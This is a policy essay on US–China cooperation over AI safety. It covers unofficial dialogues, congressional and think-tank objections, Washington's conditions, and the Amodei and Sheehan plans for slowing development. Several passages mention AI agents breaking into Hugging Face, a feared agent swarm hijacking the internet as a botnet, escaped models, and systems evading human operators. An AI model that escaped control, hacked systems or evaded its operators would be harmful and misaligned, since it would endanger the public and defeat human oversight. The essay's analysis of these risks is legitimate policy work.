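The results of these dialogues reach officials mostly through the participants. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in the White House under President Barack Obama, have spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In mid-2026, *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman 2026) discussed the prospects for new government talks on the sidelines of a United Nations conference. Former officials like them know whom to brief, but a new administration does not have to listen to them.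 Li adds that the Americans who attend these meetings and those who advise Congress on competition with China mostly work in different professional circles.

Chinese participants are usually closer to their government than American ones. Two members of the Chinese safety network CnAISDA, for example, are agencies with direct government ties. Chinese participants' views can reach officials more easily, but their American counterparts cannot be sure whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent judgement or the state's position. One-party rule does hamper unofficial work in this way, though how much depends on the purpose. A scientist who cannot contradict official policy is a poor partner for assessing how likely a model is to escape control, but a participant who stays close to the official line is useful to Americans who want to learn what Beijing might accept.

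Unofficial contact also has limits because China's government is so centralised. Kyle Chan of Brookings told an audience in Washington in October 2026 that official dialogue matters because it shows approval from China's top leaders, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without that approval, a Chinese official who hears a good idea from a professor has little reason to risk acting on it.

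### Did research cooperation survive?

Li's essay is the fullest statement of the popular claim that cooperation between governments collapsed after January 2025 while cooperation between researchers "intensified". Li argues that private money and personal networks protected the researchers. Li contrasts this with US–China cooperation on climate change, which depended on political sponsors and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term.

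There is good evidence that these dialogues have survived. Besides the updated glossary and the meetings in Shanghai and London, researchers from the Safe AI Forum visited Fudan University in March 2026 to compare how the two countries regulate frontier models. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries, and the 2026 edition drew on more people from more countries.

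The evidence for growth is much weaker. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met three times in their first twelve months and only twice in the next nineteen. Li gives no count of meetings or joint papers before and after Trump's return. The examples are mainly statements, definitions and policy papers, and none is a joint experiment by American and Chinese laboratories. The term "research cooperation" therefore overstates what continued, which was mostly an exchange of views with some shared drafting.

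Li wrote that no bilateral framework on AI had followed the two presidents' meeting in October 2025 and that there might not be one under Trump. The two governments have since agreed to a standing dialogue. Private funders helped keep the unofficial meetings going, but the meetings probably also survived because the Chinese government found them useful or harmless. Chinese universities and state-linked institutes could hardly have hosted foreign experts for years if Beijing had objected.

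### Effects on policy

The Lima pledge is the most obvious possible effect of the unofficial dialogues. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and national security for five years when Biden and Xi made it. However, the pledge matched existing American policy, and Washington did not need scholars to suggest asking China for the same. Showing influence would require an official who credits the dialogue, or wording that moved from an expert text into the pledge, and no public record of either has surfaced. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the subject, but that is a guess.

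The case that unofficial dialogue influenced the governments is slightly stronger for the incident channel. Days before the Beijing summit in May 2026, a scholar at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", according to aisafetychina. Four months later the governments agreed to set up such a channel. But American officials proposed it at the New York talks, and hotlines are so common in diplomacy that they could easily have had the idea on their own.

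The glossary has had no visible effect on the official texts. In September 2026, two years after it first appeared, the two governments still used different names for the technology. Li also notes that nothing feeds the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. The essay's clearest example of an expert carrying ideas into government is Jade Leung, who went from an Oxford research centre to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. That is a real effect, but on the British government rather than the American or Chinese one.

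The Americans who visited China in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI had no obvious success either. Two weeks later, the concern that emerged from the summit was misuse by terrorists and criminals.

Experts who meet unofficially may also expect too much of governments. In 2026, Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research centre GovAI, polled people who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and people in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. Kimmel asked both groups to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them.

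Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. The negotiators have seen many talks with China fail, which may make them too pessimistic about a new subject. But they know which promises officials can get approved, and a statement that satisfies everyone at an unofficial meeting may still go further than either government would accept.

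## The case against cooperating with an authoritarian government

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known version of this case in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a summit whose closing statement the United States declined to sign. He said that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term" and means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He added that some of these regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda.

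Vance named no country, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, which Chinese companies sell around the world. He was warning governments that might buy such technology, not discussing an exchange of alerts about runaway AI agents, and 15 months later the same administration agreed to talks with Beijing on AI. Anyone who uses the speech against safety cooperation needs further reasons. American politicians and analysts have offered five, which differ a good deal in strength.

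### Opposition in Congress

Much of the opposition comes from the bipartisan House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. On 18 September 2026, five days before Xi arrived in Washington, its Republican chair, John Moolenaar, urged Trump to make no concessions and to tighten limits on technology, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). In April the committee had reported that China was deliberately trying to steal American AI models, as Moolenaar recalls in the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026).

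The committee's Democrats take a similar position on technology in the priorities they published the day before Trump's May summit in Beijing (Select Committee Democrats, 2026). Raja Krishnamoorthi said Trump must not trade away export controls. André Carson wanted AI built on American values rather than a "dystopian CCP vision of surveillance and censorship".

When asked how Washington should approach AI talks with China, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by discussing chip sales. He compared the chips to F-35 fighters, which the United States does not sell to China because it wants to stay ahead, according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China* (2026). With every chip, he said, "we are selling them a little Chinese hacker".

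Fewer members have opposed the talks themselves, and they are not all from one party. When Semafor asked senators in May about a channel with Beijing, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and saw no path to cooperation at the time. The Republican James Lankford supported the administration's approach, and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to it but wanted details. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced models and to consider a mutual pause in developing them, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

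### "Safety" as protection for the party

Critics argue that a government that uses AI to watch and censor its citizens will call a system safe when it does not threaten the government's rule. They therefore fear that a joint safety standard would include Beijing's idea of harmful speech.

Beijing's use of technology for political control is well documented. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 study by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, examines a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app fed a police database that flagged residents for investigation. The app's code listed 36 types of people on whom officers should collect data and treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Unusually high electricity use could also prompt an investigation. Many of the rules were simple. For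 example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the system flagged the driver for investigation. The app shows that the authorities were willing to monitor residents this closely and did not need a frontier model to do it.

Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems abroad. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance. Chinese firms supplied the technology in 63 countries and American firms in 32. Feldstein's count does not measure whether governments abused it. The buyers of Chinese systems include many elected governments, and 51 per cent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies.

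The evidence of censorship in Chinese models is more recent. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, tested Chinese and American models on 145 political questions. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused roughly a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent. In 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI works for a rival government, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's, and China's content rules give AI companies good reason to build models this way.

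Ambiguous terms could allow Beijing to bring censorship into a joint agreement, though it would not necessarily do so. Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled negotiators, notes that Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable" and for preventing "malicious use". An American official might take "malicious use" to mean generating instructions for making nerve gas, while a Chinese official could also include writing an essay on the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

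Kimmel would leave censorship out, since the two governments will never agree on it, and work on dangers that threaten both. Chinese priorities also seem to be changing. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), the research group Concordia AI found that concern in China had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, and a rise in academic papers is weak evidence about the party's intentions.

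### Nobody at home to expose a breach

An analyst writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing favours international limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". The analyst expects American companies to mostly obey the rules that followed from a treaty, because it would have the force of law, but expects Communist Party members to make sure that Chinese companies did not. The analyst compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

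Germany broke the military limits of the Treaty of Versailles in the 1920s, when it was a democracy. But in 1926 an opposition politician, Philipp Scheidemann, described the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union in parliament. Elections did not stop the cheating, but they did produce someone who could reveal it without disappearing, and China has nobody who could do the same. The German comparison therefore supports the worry that a dictatorship's cheating would go unexposed better than it supports the claim that only dictatorships cheat. Neither comparison can establish that Beijing has already decided to break a future agreement.

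A closer parallel is the 1972 ban on biological weapons. *AI Dialogue with China*, an analysis from the free-market think tank R Street, recalls that the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The countries that complied limited themselves without seeing the breach. R Street fears the same with AI, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a research programme obeys a treaty. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, drew the same conclusion in September 2026. Contrasting China with the Soviet Union, he said "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

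Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce. Restraint would make sense only if each government was confident enough that the other was restrained too. Sacks, though, argues that no adequate checks exist.

A free press matters more for checking some promises than others. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign laboratories can test whether a released model will help make a pathogen without relying on Chinese journalists, but they cannot test a model that a company or the army does not release. China's lack of independent courts and newspapers is therefore a serious disadvantage in checking promises about hidden training runs, and no one has fully answered this objection.

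### Talks that buy time and standing

Critics also suspect that Beijing cares more about holding talks than about reaching a result. Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing regards safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, and cites the Geneva meeting, where the Chinese delegates complained about export controls. In May 2026, McGuire estimated that China was only eight months behind and expected it to refuse any serious limit while it believed it could close the gap.

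Kimmel, who does not share the critics' conclusion, also reports their arguments that long negotiations delay changes Beijing does not want and that taking part lets China present itself as a "responsible power". *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, warns that a stable relationship could restrain American responses while Chinese pressure continued. Harding would measure stability by whether China stops coercing others rather than by whether the leaders keep meeting.

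The critics disagree about what Beijing wants. The NIPP analyst believes that China is eager for AI arms control because it trails in foundation models and expects to cheat. McGuire believes that Chinese strategists distrust arms control and blame it for weakening the Soviet Union. Both could be partly right if Beijing likes calling for agreements but dislikes signing binding ones. However, a government that avoids signing treaties cannot also be relying on one to constrain the United States.

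Talks give China time only if the United States slows down during them, and it has not. After the September summit, Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its lead, according to CBS News. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models had grown by late November.

A more realistic danger is a concession made alongside the talks. While Trump was in Beijing in May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared licences for about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The licences show how easily a trade-minded administration can give away what the critics most want to protect. They are not evidence that Beijing extracted the concession through an AI dialogue, since American officials said the leaders had not discussed chip controls. A reply published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) accepts this worry and supports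 holding the talks while rejecting any bargain that exchanges chips for safety promises.

Critics also complain that cooperation gives Xi prestige, which is harder to measure. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, mostly over trade and security, and a session between officials on AI adds little to the standing Xi gained from those meetings.

### Methods that could help the security services

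Even an honest exchange of safety research might be useful to the Chinese police or military. The training that makes a model refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent can also make it refuse to discuss a banned religious movement. Software that finds terrorists by scanning users' conversations can also find dissidents. A good test of hacking skill is a collection of hacking problems, and would be useful to a military cyber unit.

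Members of Congress usually express this worry as a fear of theft. Blumenthal told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. In November, Moolenaar focused on chips, describing in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026) an investigation into whether a company that had obtained more than $12 billion of advanced chips had smuggled them to China. The allegation is serious, but it concerns trade enforcement, and any smuggling would not have depended on a safety dialogue.

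Some of the fear is out of date, because Chinese companies already censor their models effectively without American help, and researchers publish much of the work on training models to refuse requests. Sharing unpublished tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons is a better reason for caution. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would therefore keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda and limit the talks to technical best practice. Companies also restrict access themselves. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites.

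A narrow exchange could still leak information. But not cooperating is also risky if Chinese developers release a model without a precaution that American developers could have quickly explained. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Anyone in the world, including Americans, can download Kimi K2.5.

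### A world led by Chinese AI

Some critics of cooperation worry most about which country leads in AI. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that AI would decide whether America and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" led in almost every technology. In that testimony, published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling the engines that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. Members of both parties on the House China committee also argue that America, not an authoritarian power, must lead the AI revolution, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

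A China that led in AI could press other countries to accept its terms without breaking any agreement. If losing the lead would be a catastrophe, then a safety measure that slows American laboratories by six months is justified only if it prevents something nearly as bad.

Critics of the race answer that it creates its own dangers. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) warns that a government that thinks its rival is about to win might attack the rival's data centres, and that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. It quotes the 2017 warning of Dario Amodei, now a leading advocate of keeping ahead of China, that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The essay also plays down China's military use of AI and describes the country's leading developers as civilian companies with few or no links to the army. Moolenaar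 points out that the US Department of War lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company.

Pottinger's fear and the fear of a race can both be justified. Pottinger recommended letting China struggle to develop its own technology, ending sales of advanced chips to it, and persuading allies to tighten their controls. American officials could follow all three recommendations and still warn Beijing about an escaped model. In November, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued for doing both. He said the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

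### Talks, treaties and hotlines

Most of the critics accept some kind of conversation. Moolenaar said in November that it was important for Trump to meet Xi and Putin to reduce nuclear risk, though he expected no agreement.

| Critic | Talks with Beijing | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Yes, on safety alone and with much tighter export controls | Unattainable until the American lead is much larger |
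| R Street | Yes, including crisis channels and voluntary norms | No |
| Harding | Possible, with no concessions on chips | Sceptical of anything that Washington cannot enforce or verify |
| Moolenaar | Yes on nuclear risk; no concessions on technology | Expects none on nuclear risk |
| Blumenthal | Very wary; saw no path in May 2026 | Doubts that China is a trustworthy partner |

Vance's claim that partnerships with authoritarian governments never pay off would, if applied to safety talks, rule out more than McGuire and R Street's analysts oppose. They object to promises that would restrain American companies, which a telephone line would not do.

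R Street's analysts value Washington's hotline with Moscow, an earlier authoritarian rival, because it kept the two adversaries in contact during crises. They want crisis channels with China too. McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, points out that nuclear negotiations with Moscow achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months after it, the two governments signed the hotline agreement and a treaty limiting nuclear tests. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders lack the sense of responsibility that the crisis produced because they never went through one like it.

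The Soviet case is evidence against treating one-party rule as a bar to agreement. Moscow had no free press or independent courts in 1963, and it later cheated on the biological weapons ban, yet few of today's critics would say Washington should have refused the hotline. A columnist on the conservative site Townhall (2026) agrees with Sun Chenghao that a shared threat can substitute for trust, and wanted the May summit to produce one sentence on shared AI risk and a named official on each side to coordinate.

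A crisis line works only if the other side answers. Kimmel recalls that in 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on a line set up for such moments, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. If an AI alert went unanswered, Washington would be roughly where it would have been without a channel, or worse off if officials had come to count on a reply.

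## The case for limited cooperation, and Washington's conditions

Under both Biden and Trump, American officials have restricted China's access to advanced chips while talking to Beijing about the dangers of AI. They consider the two compatible because chip rules and warnings about runaway systems can both serve American interests. People who favour this limited cooperation disagree about how much talks can achieve and how much American companies can reasonably slow down.

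### Restrictions and talks under Biden

The Biden administration acted to protect the US lead in technology before it held talks with China on AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other basic technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued the first broad export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls were still in force when the Geneva talks opened in May 2024. Biden's officials described their wider policy as managing competition responsibly, which meant talking to Beijing to keep rivalry from turning into conflict.

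Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra justified the controls by arguing that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view, and that Washington should therefore assume any Chinese technology useful to the army will reach it. Chhabra regards hardware as the American advantage for the next several years, because the United States and its partners in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan dominate chipmaking and China cannot yet replace them.

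That argument depends on China's political system, since its premise is that a Chinese company cannot refuse the state. But it is an argument for withholding chips, and Chhabra still took part in the Geneva talks.

Some former officials value talks mainly for what Americans can learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" at an event in July 2026. Chu said that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going, what has failed, and which weaknesses the United States might exploit. This benefit requires no Chinese concession, but Chinese delegates who think the Americans are looking for weaknesses will have good reason to tell them little.

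### The Trump administration's reasoning

Trump dismissed calls to slow down AI on 14 September 2026, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Ten days later he discussed AI risks with Xi at the White House.

Bessent has done the most to explain how cooperation fits with competition. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, he said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". After the Shenzhen summit he told CNBC that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. The Straits Times reported that he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

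Bessent treats the US lead in AI as a safety measure. That makes sense for hacking, where defenders with a stronger model can find and fix flaws before attackers with a weaker one discover them. But the lead does nothing about accidents at the leading companies, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

### The conditions

American officials have not published a list of conditions. The ones in the table come from Trump's remarks to reporters at the end of Xi's visit, which CBS News recorded; his interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*; and Bessent's statements in November.

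| Condition | Speaker and date (2026) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the American lead | Trump, 26 September | "we're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way" |
| | Trump, 8 November | "I don't want to put us in a deep second position" |
| Share no technology | Trump, 26 September | "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" |
| Keep chip controls out of the bargain | No explicit statement; the nearest is Bessent, 20 November | "the proper chip restrictions are in place" |
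| Keep humans in command | Bessent, 10 November | "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" |
| | Bessent, 20 November | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" |
| Expect differences to remain | Bessent, 10 November | "our interests will not always coincide" |

Trump repeats the first condition most often, and it limits what he will accept at home as well as abroad. In the CBS interview, he said he did not mind guardrails and would work with the Democrats on them after their victory in the midterm elections, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He objected to rules that would put the country behind China.

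The second condition is hard to reconcile with Bessent's offer. Trump said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. Six weeks later, according to The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump may have been referring to the models themselves and Bessent to ways of testing them. Neither has said publicly what would count as integration, and some testing methods also help developers build stronger models.

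No official seems to have said explicitly that Washington will refuse to trade chip controls for safety promises, but officials' actions suggest it. They left the controls out of their September proposal for an alert system and tightened them in November. The administration does, however, relax controls for other reasons, as when it cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese firms in May.

Human command would bind American commanders too, so it is more a shared rule than a condition. Bessent's first phrase refers to the technology in general, and only his later remarks are about the armed forces.

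The last condition is to keep expectations modest. Bessent told his New York audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and said that their approaches would not always converge. Negotiating on that basis does not mean asking China to become more like the United States.

### No demand for political change

No official in either administration appears to have made AI talks conditional on a change in China's political system. Trump had an easy opportunity to raise the subject on CBS, when he said that China had no guardrails on AI and the interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that it had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered by comparing Xi's power with his own, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes him as saying that his own was "pretty strong, but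 it's not quite that strong".

Neither Vance's warning in Paris nor the American complaint in Geneva about Chinese misuse of AI became such a condition.

Washington's allies in industry treat China's political system mainly as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 paper on how AI competition might look in 2028: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." China could meet all of Washington's stated conditions without holding an election, but the first condition would require it not to overtake the United States.

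### Amodei's plan: slow down, but only as far as the lead allows

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. On 12 September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to start slowing down (Amodei, 2026).

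Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

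His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

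Amodei wrote that in the second step, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes this passage to attack it.

If the leading side slows down to work on safety, it can gain only as much time as its lead before its rival catches up. Suppose Chinese companies are nine months behind and both sides move at the same speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 18 months. In that time the Americans have made nine months of progress instead of 18, so they have gained nine months for safety work. If they drop to a quarter of their speed, the Chinese catch up after 12 months. The Americans have then made three months of progress instead of 12, so the gain is again nine months.

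That is why Amodei wants America's lead to grow. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wants action against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks a lead that widens over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

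The negotiations would start small, with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

Amodei has held a version of this view since at least February 2025. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that he wanted the United States to keep a two-year lead through export controls and spend part of it on safety. He then saw little Chinese interest in American safety proposals. In late November 2026, he welcomed the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

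The plan has a timing problem. Amodei expects a dangerous swarm within a year, but he expects the lead to become large enough for serious bargaining only in three to five years. In between, he relies on American companies to restrain themselves and on controls to hold China back. Neither would stop an accident in a Chinese laboratory in 2027, though the narrow early agreements might make one less likely.

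Amodei also wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, which treats an accident at an American company as the reason for alarm and acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The chip controls Amodei asks for would also hurt Anthropic's rivals, though a commercial interest does not make his argument wrong.

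### Sheehan's plan: "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding agreements with real force are possible now. Under the approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", each government would instead reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does.

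Talks would have two purposes. The first is to make systems in both countries safer by sharing information about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as evading a human operator. Sheehan would decide what to share by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. By that rule, Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

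The second purpose is for each side to know what the other is doing. Sheehan argues that without information, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety in a reckless race. Trump made this mistake when he claimed that China has no guardrails. Beijing has spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing of models, which Sheehan calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulation. It began as a way to protect the party's control of information, and Sheehan would not copy it. But a president who believes it does not exist will overestimate how much caution would disadvantage the United States.

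Sheehan says that trust between the two powers is unrealistic and unnecessary. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans should not simply believe them, but can ask how they test for it. People who have worked on a problem answer differently from people who have not, so the Americans can learn how well the other side understands the danger, though not what it intends. This is sensible, but it works only if the participants know the subject, and the economic officials who lead the current dialogue are not AI specialists.

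Sheehan argues that if Chinese officials offer more safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, the United States "should walk away", because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

### Where the two plans part

Amodei and Sheehan would both keep the chip controls and talk to Beijing. But Amodei's plan depends on America's lead in AI, because the lead determines how long American companies can slow down and, he believes, how much Beijing will concede. Sheehan's plan would work with a large lead or none, and he warns that America's advantage in safety testing may not last, since Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power.

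Amodei and Sheehan also want different things from an agreement. Amodei hopes eventually for enforceable limits on how fast AI improves itself, so he has to address how compliance would be verified. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and can leave verification for later.

The choice between Amodei's and Sheehan's approaches depends largely on how soon the worst dangers arrive. If Amodei is right about the next year, better-informed officials on both sides will not be enough, and Sheehan concedes that his approach might prove insufficient. If the danger is further off, Sheehan's exchanges, which could begin at once, would leave both governments better prepared to negotiate limits later. Washington could do both. Its position in November 2026 was closer to Sheehan's than to Amodei's, because Bessent offered to exchange testing methods while Trump refused to slow down.

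### Distillation and the November chip rule

American officials believe that Chinese companies are narrowing the US lead by copying. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, of distillation. The agencies described "malicious campaigns" and said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times.

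China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge, saying that many AI companies use distillation and accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry is right that the technique is common, since developers routinely use a large model of their own to train a smaller, cheaper one. But this does not answer the American complaint, which is that the Chinese firms distilled other companies' models without permission.

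"Awareness" is also a weaker charge than directing the firms. It suggests that officials in Beijing knew and did not stop them, which would still be a bad sign for any agreement that depends on Beijing to police its companies. Despite the accusation, American and Chinese officials held their AI dialogue in New York 12 days later.

The chip rule followed the same pattern. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule limits the renting of computing power abroad by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The firm gives the effective date as 19 November, the day of the summit.

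Bessent said afterwards that Washington had curtailed remote access. If so, the effect could be large. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely.

Amodei had asked for action on remote access two months earlier, but that does not prove his essay influenced the rule. The administration was willing to tighten controls on the eve of a summit, and Beijing was willing to hold the summit anyway.

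### How large the lead is

On 26 September Trump put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, and said some people thought it was two years. In the CBS interview he said China was one year behind. Independent estimates are mostly shorter. McGuire's was eight months in May, and the upper figure in late November was nine months.

These figures describe the best models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looked at total computing power instead. It estimated in November 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much as China, which it translated into a lead of one to two years. That calculation is now a year old. Computing power is a better guide than current models to where the gap is heading, because companies need it to train the next generation, but it is a worse guide to what a Chinese hacker can do today.

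Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether any single number can meaningfully describe a country's lead in AI. A country might lead in solving mathematical problems but trail in putting AI into factories, vehicles and drones. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, but drones also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers. This objection is fair for weapons but weaker for cyberattacks, which depend much more on the model itself.

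Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. If the companies' present lead is roughly nine months, it is too short to give them that much time. By his own rule, they need a wider lead or Chinese agreement before they can slow down as much as he would like.

The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, though, because it assumes that Chinese companies would maintain their pace while American ones slowed. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as following fast behind the leader, and says that advances in one country quickly reach the other. If distillation matters as much as the American agencies believe, a slower frontier would give Chinese laboratories less to copy and so slow them somewhat too, though nobody has measured by how much.

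Many safety measures also do little to reduce the American lead. Testing a model before release, or warning Beijing about one that has escaped, does not require a company to train its next model more slowly. Washington's condition about the lead is therefore a serious obstacle only to an agreement on the pace of development.

### Whether a larger lead would make Beijing accept limits

Amodei and McGuire both expect China to negotiate seriously only when it no longer hopes to catch up. A government that thinks it is about to catch up has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place. On this view, a longer US lead makes a deal more likely.

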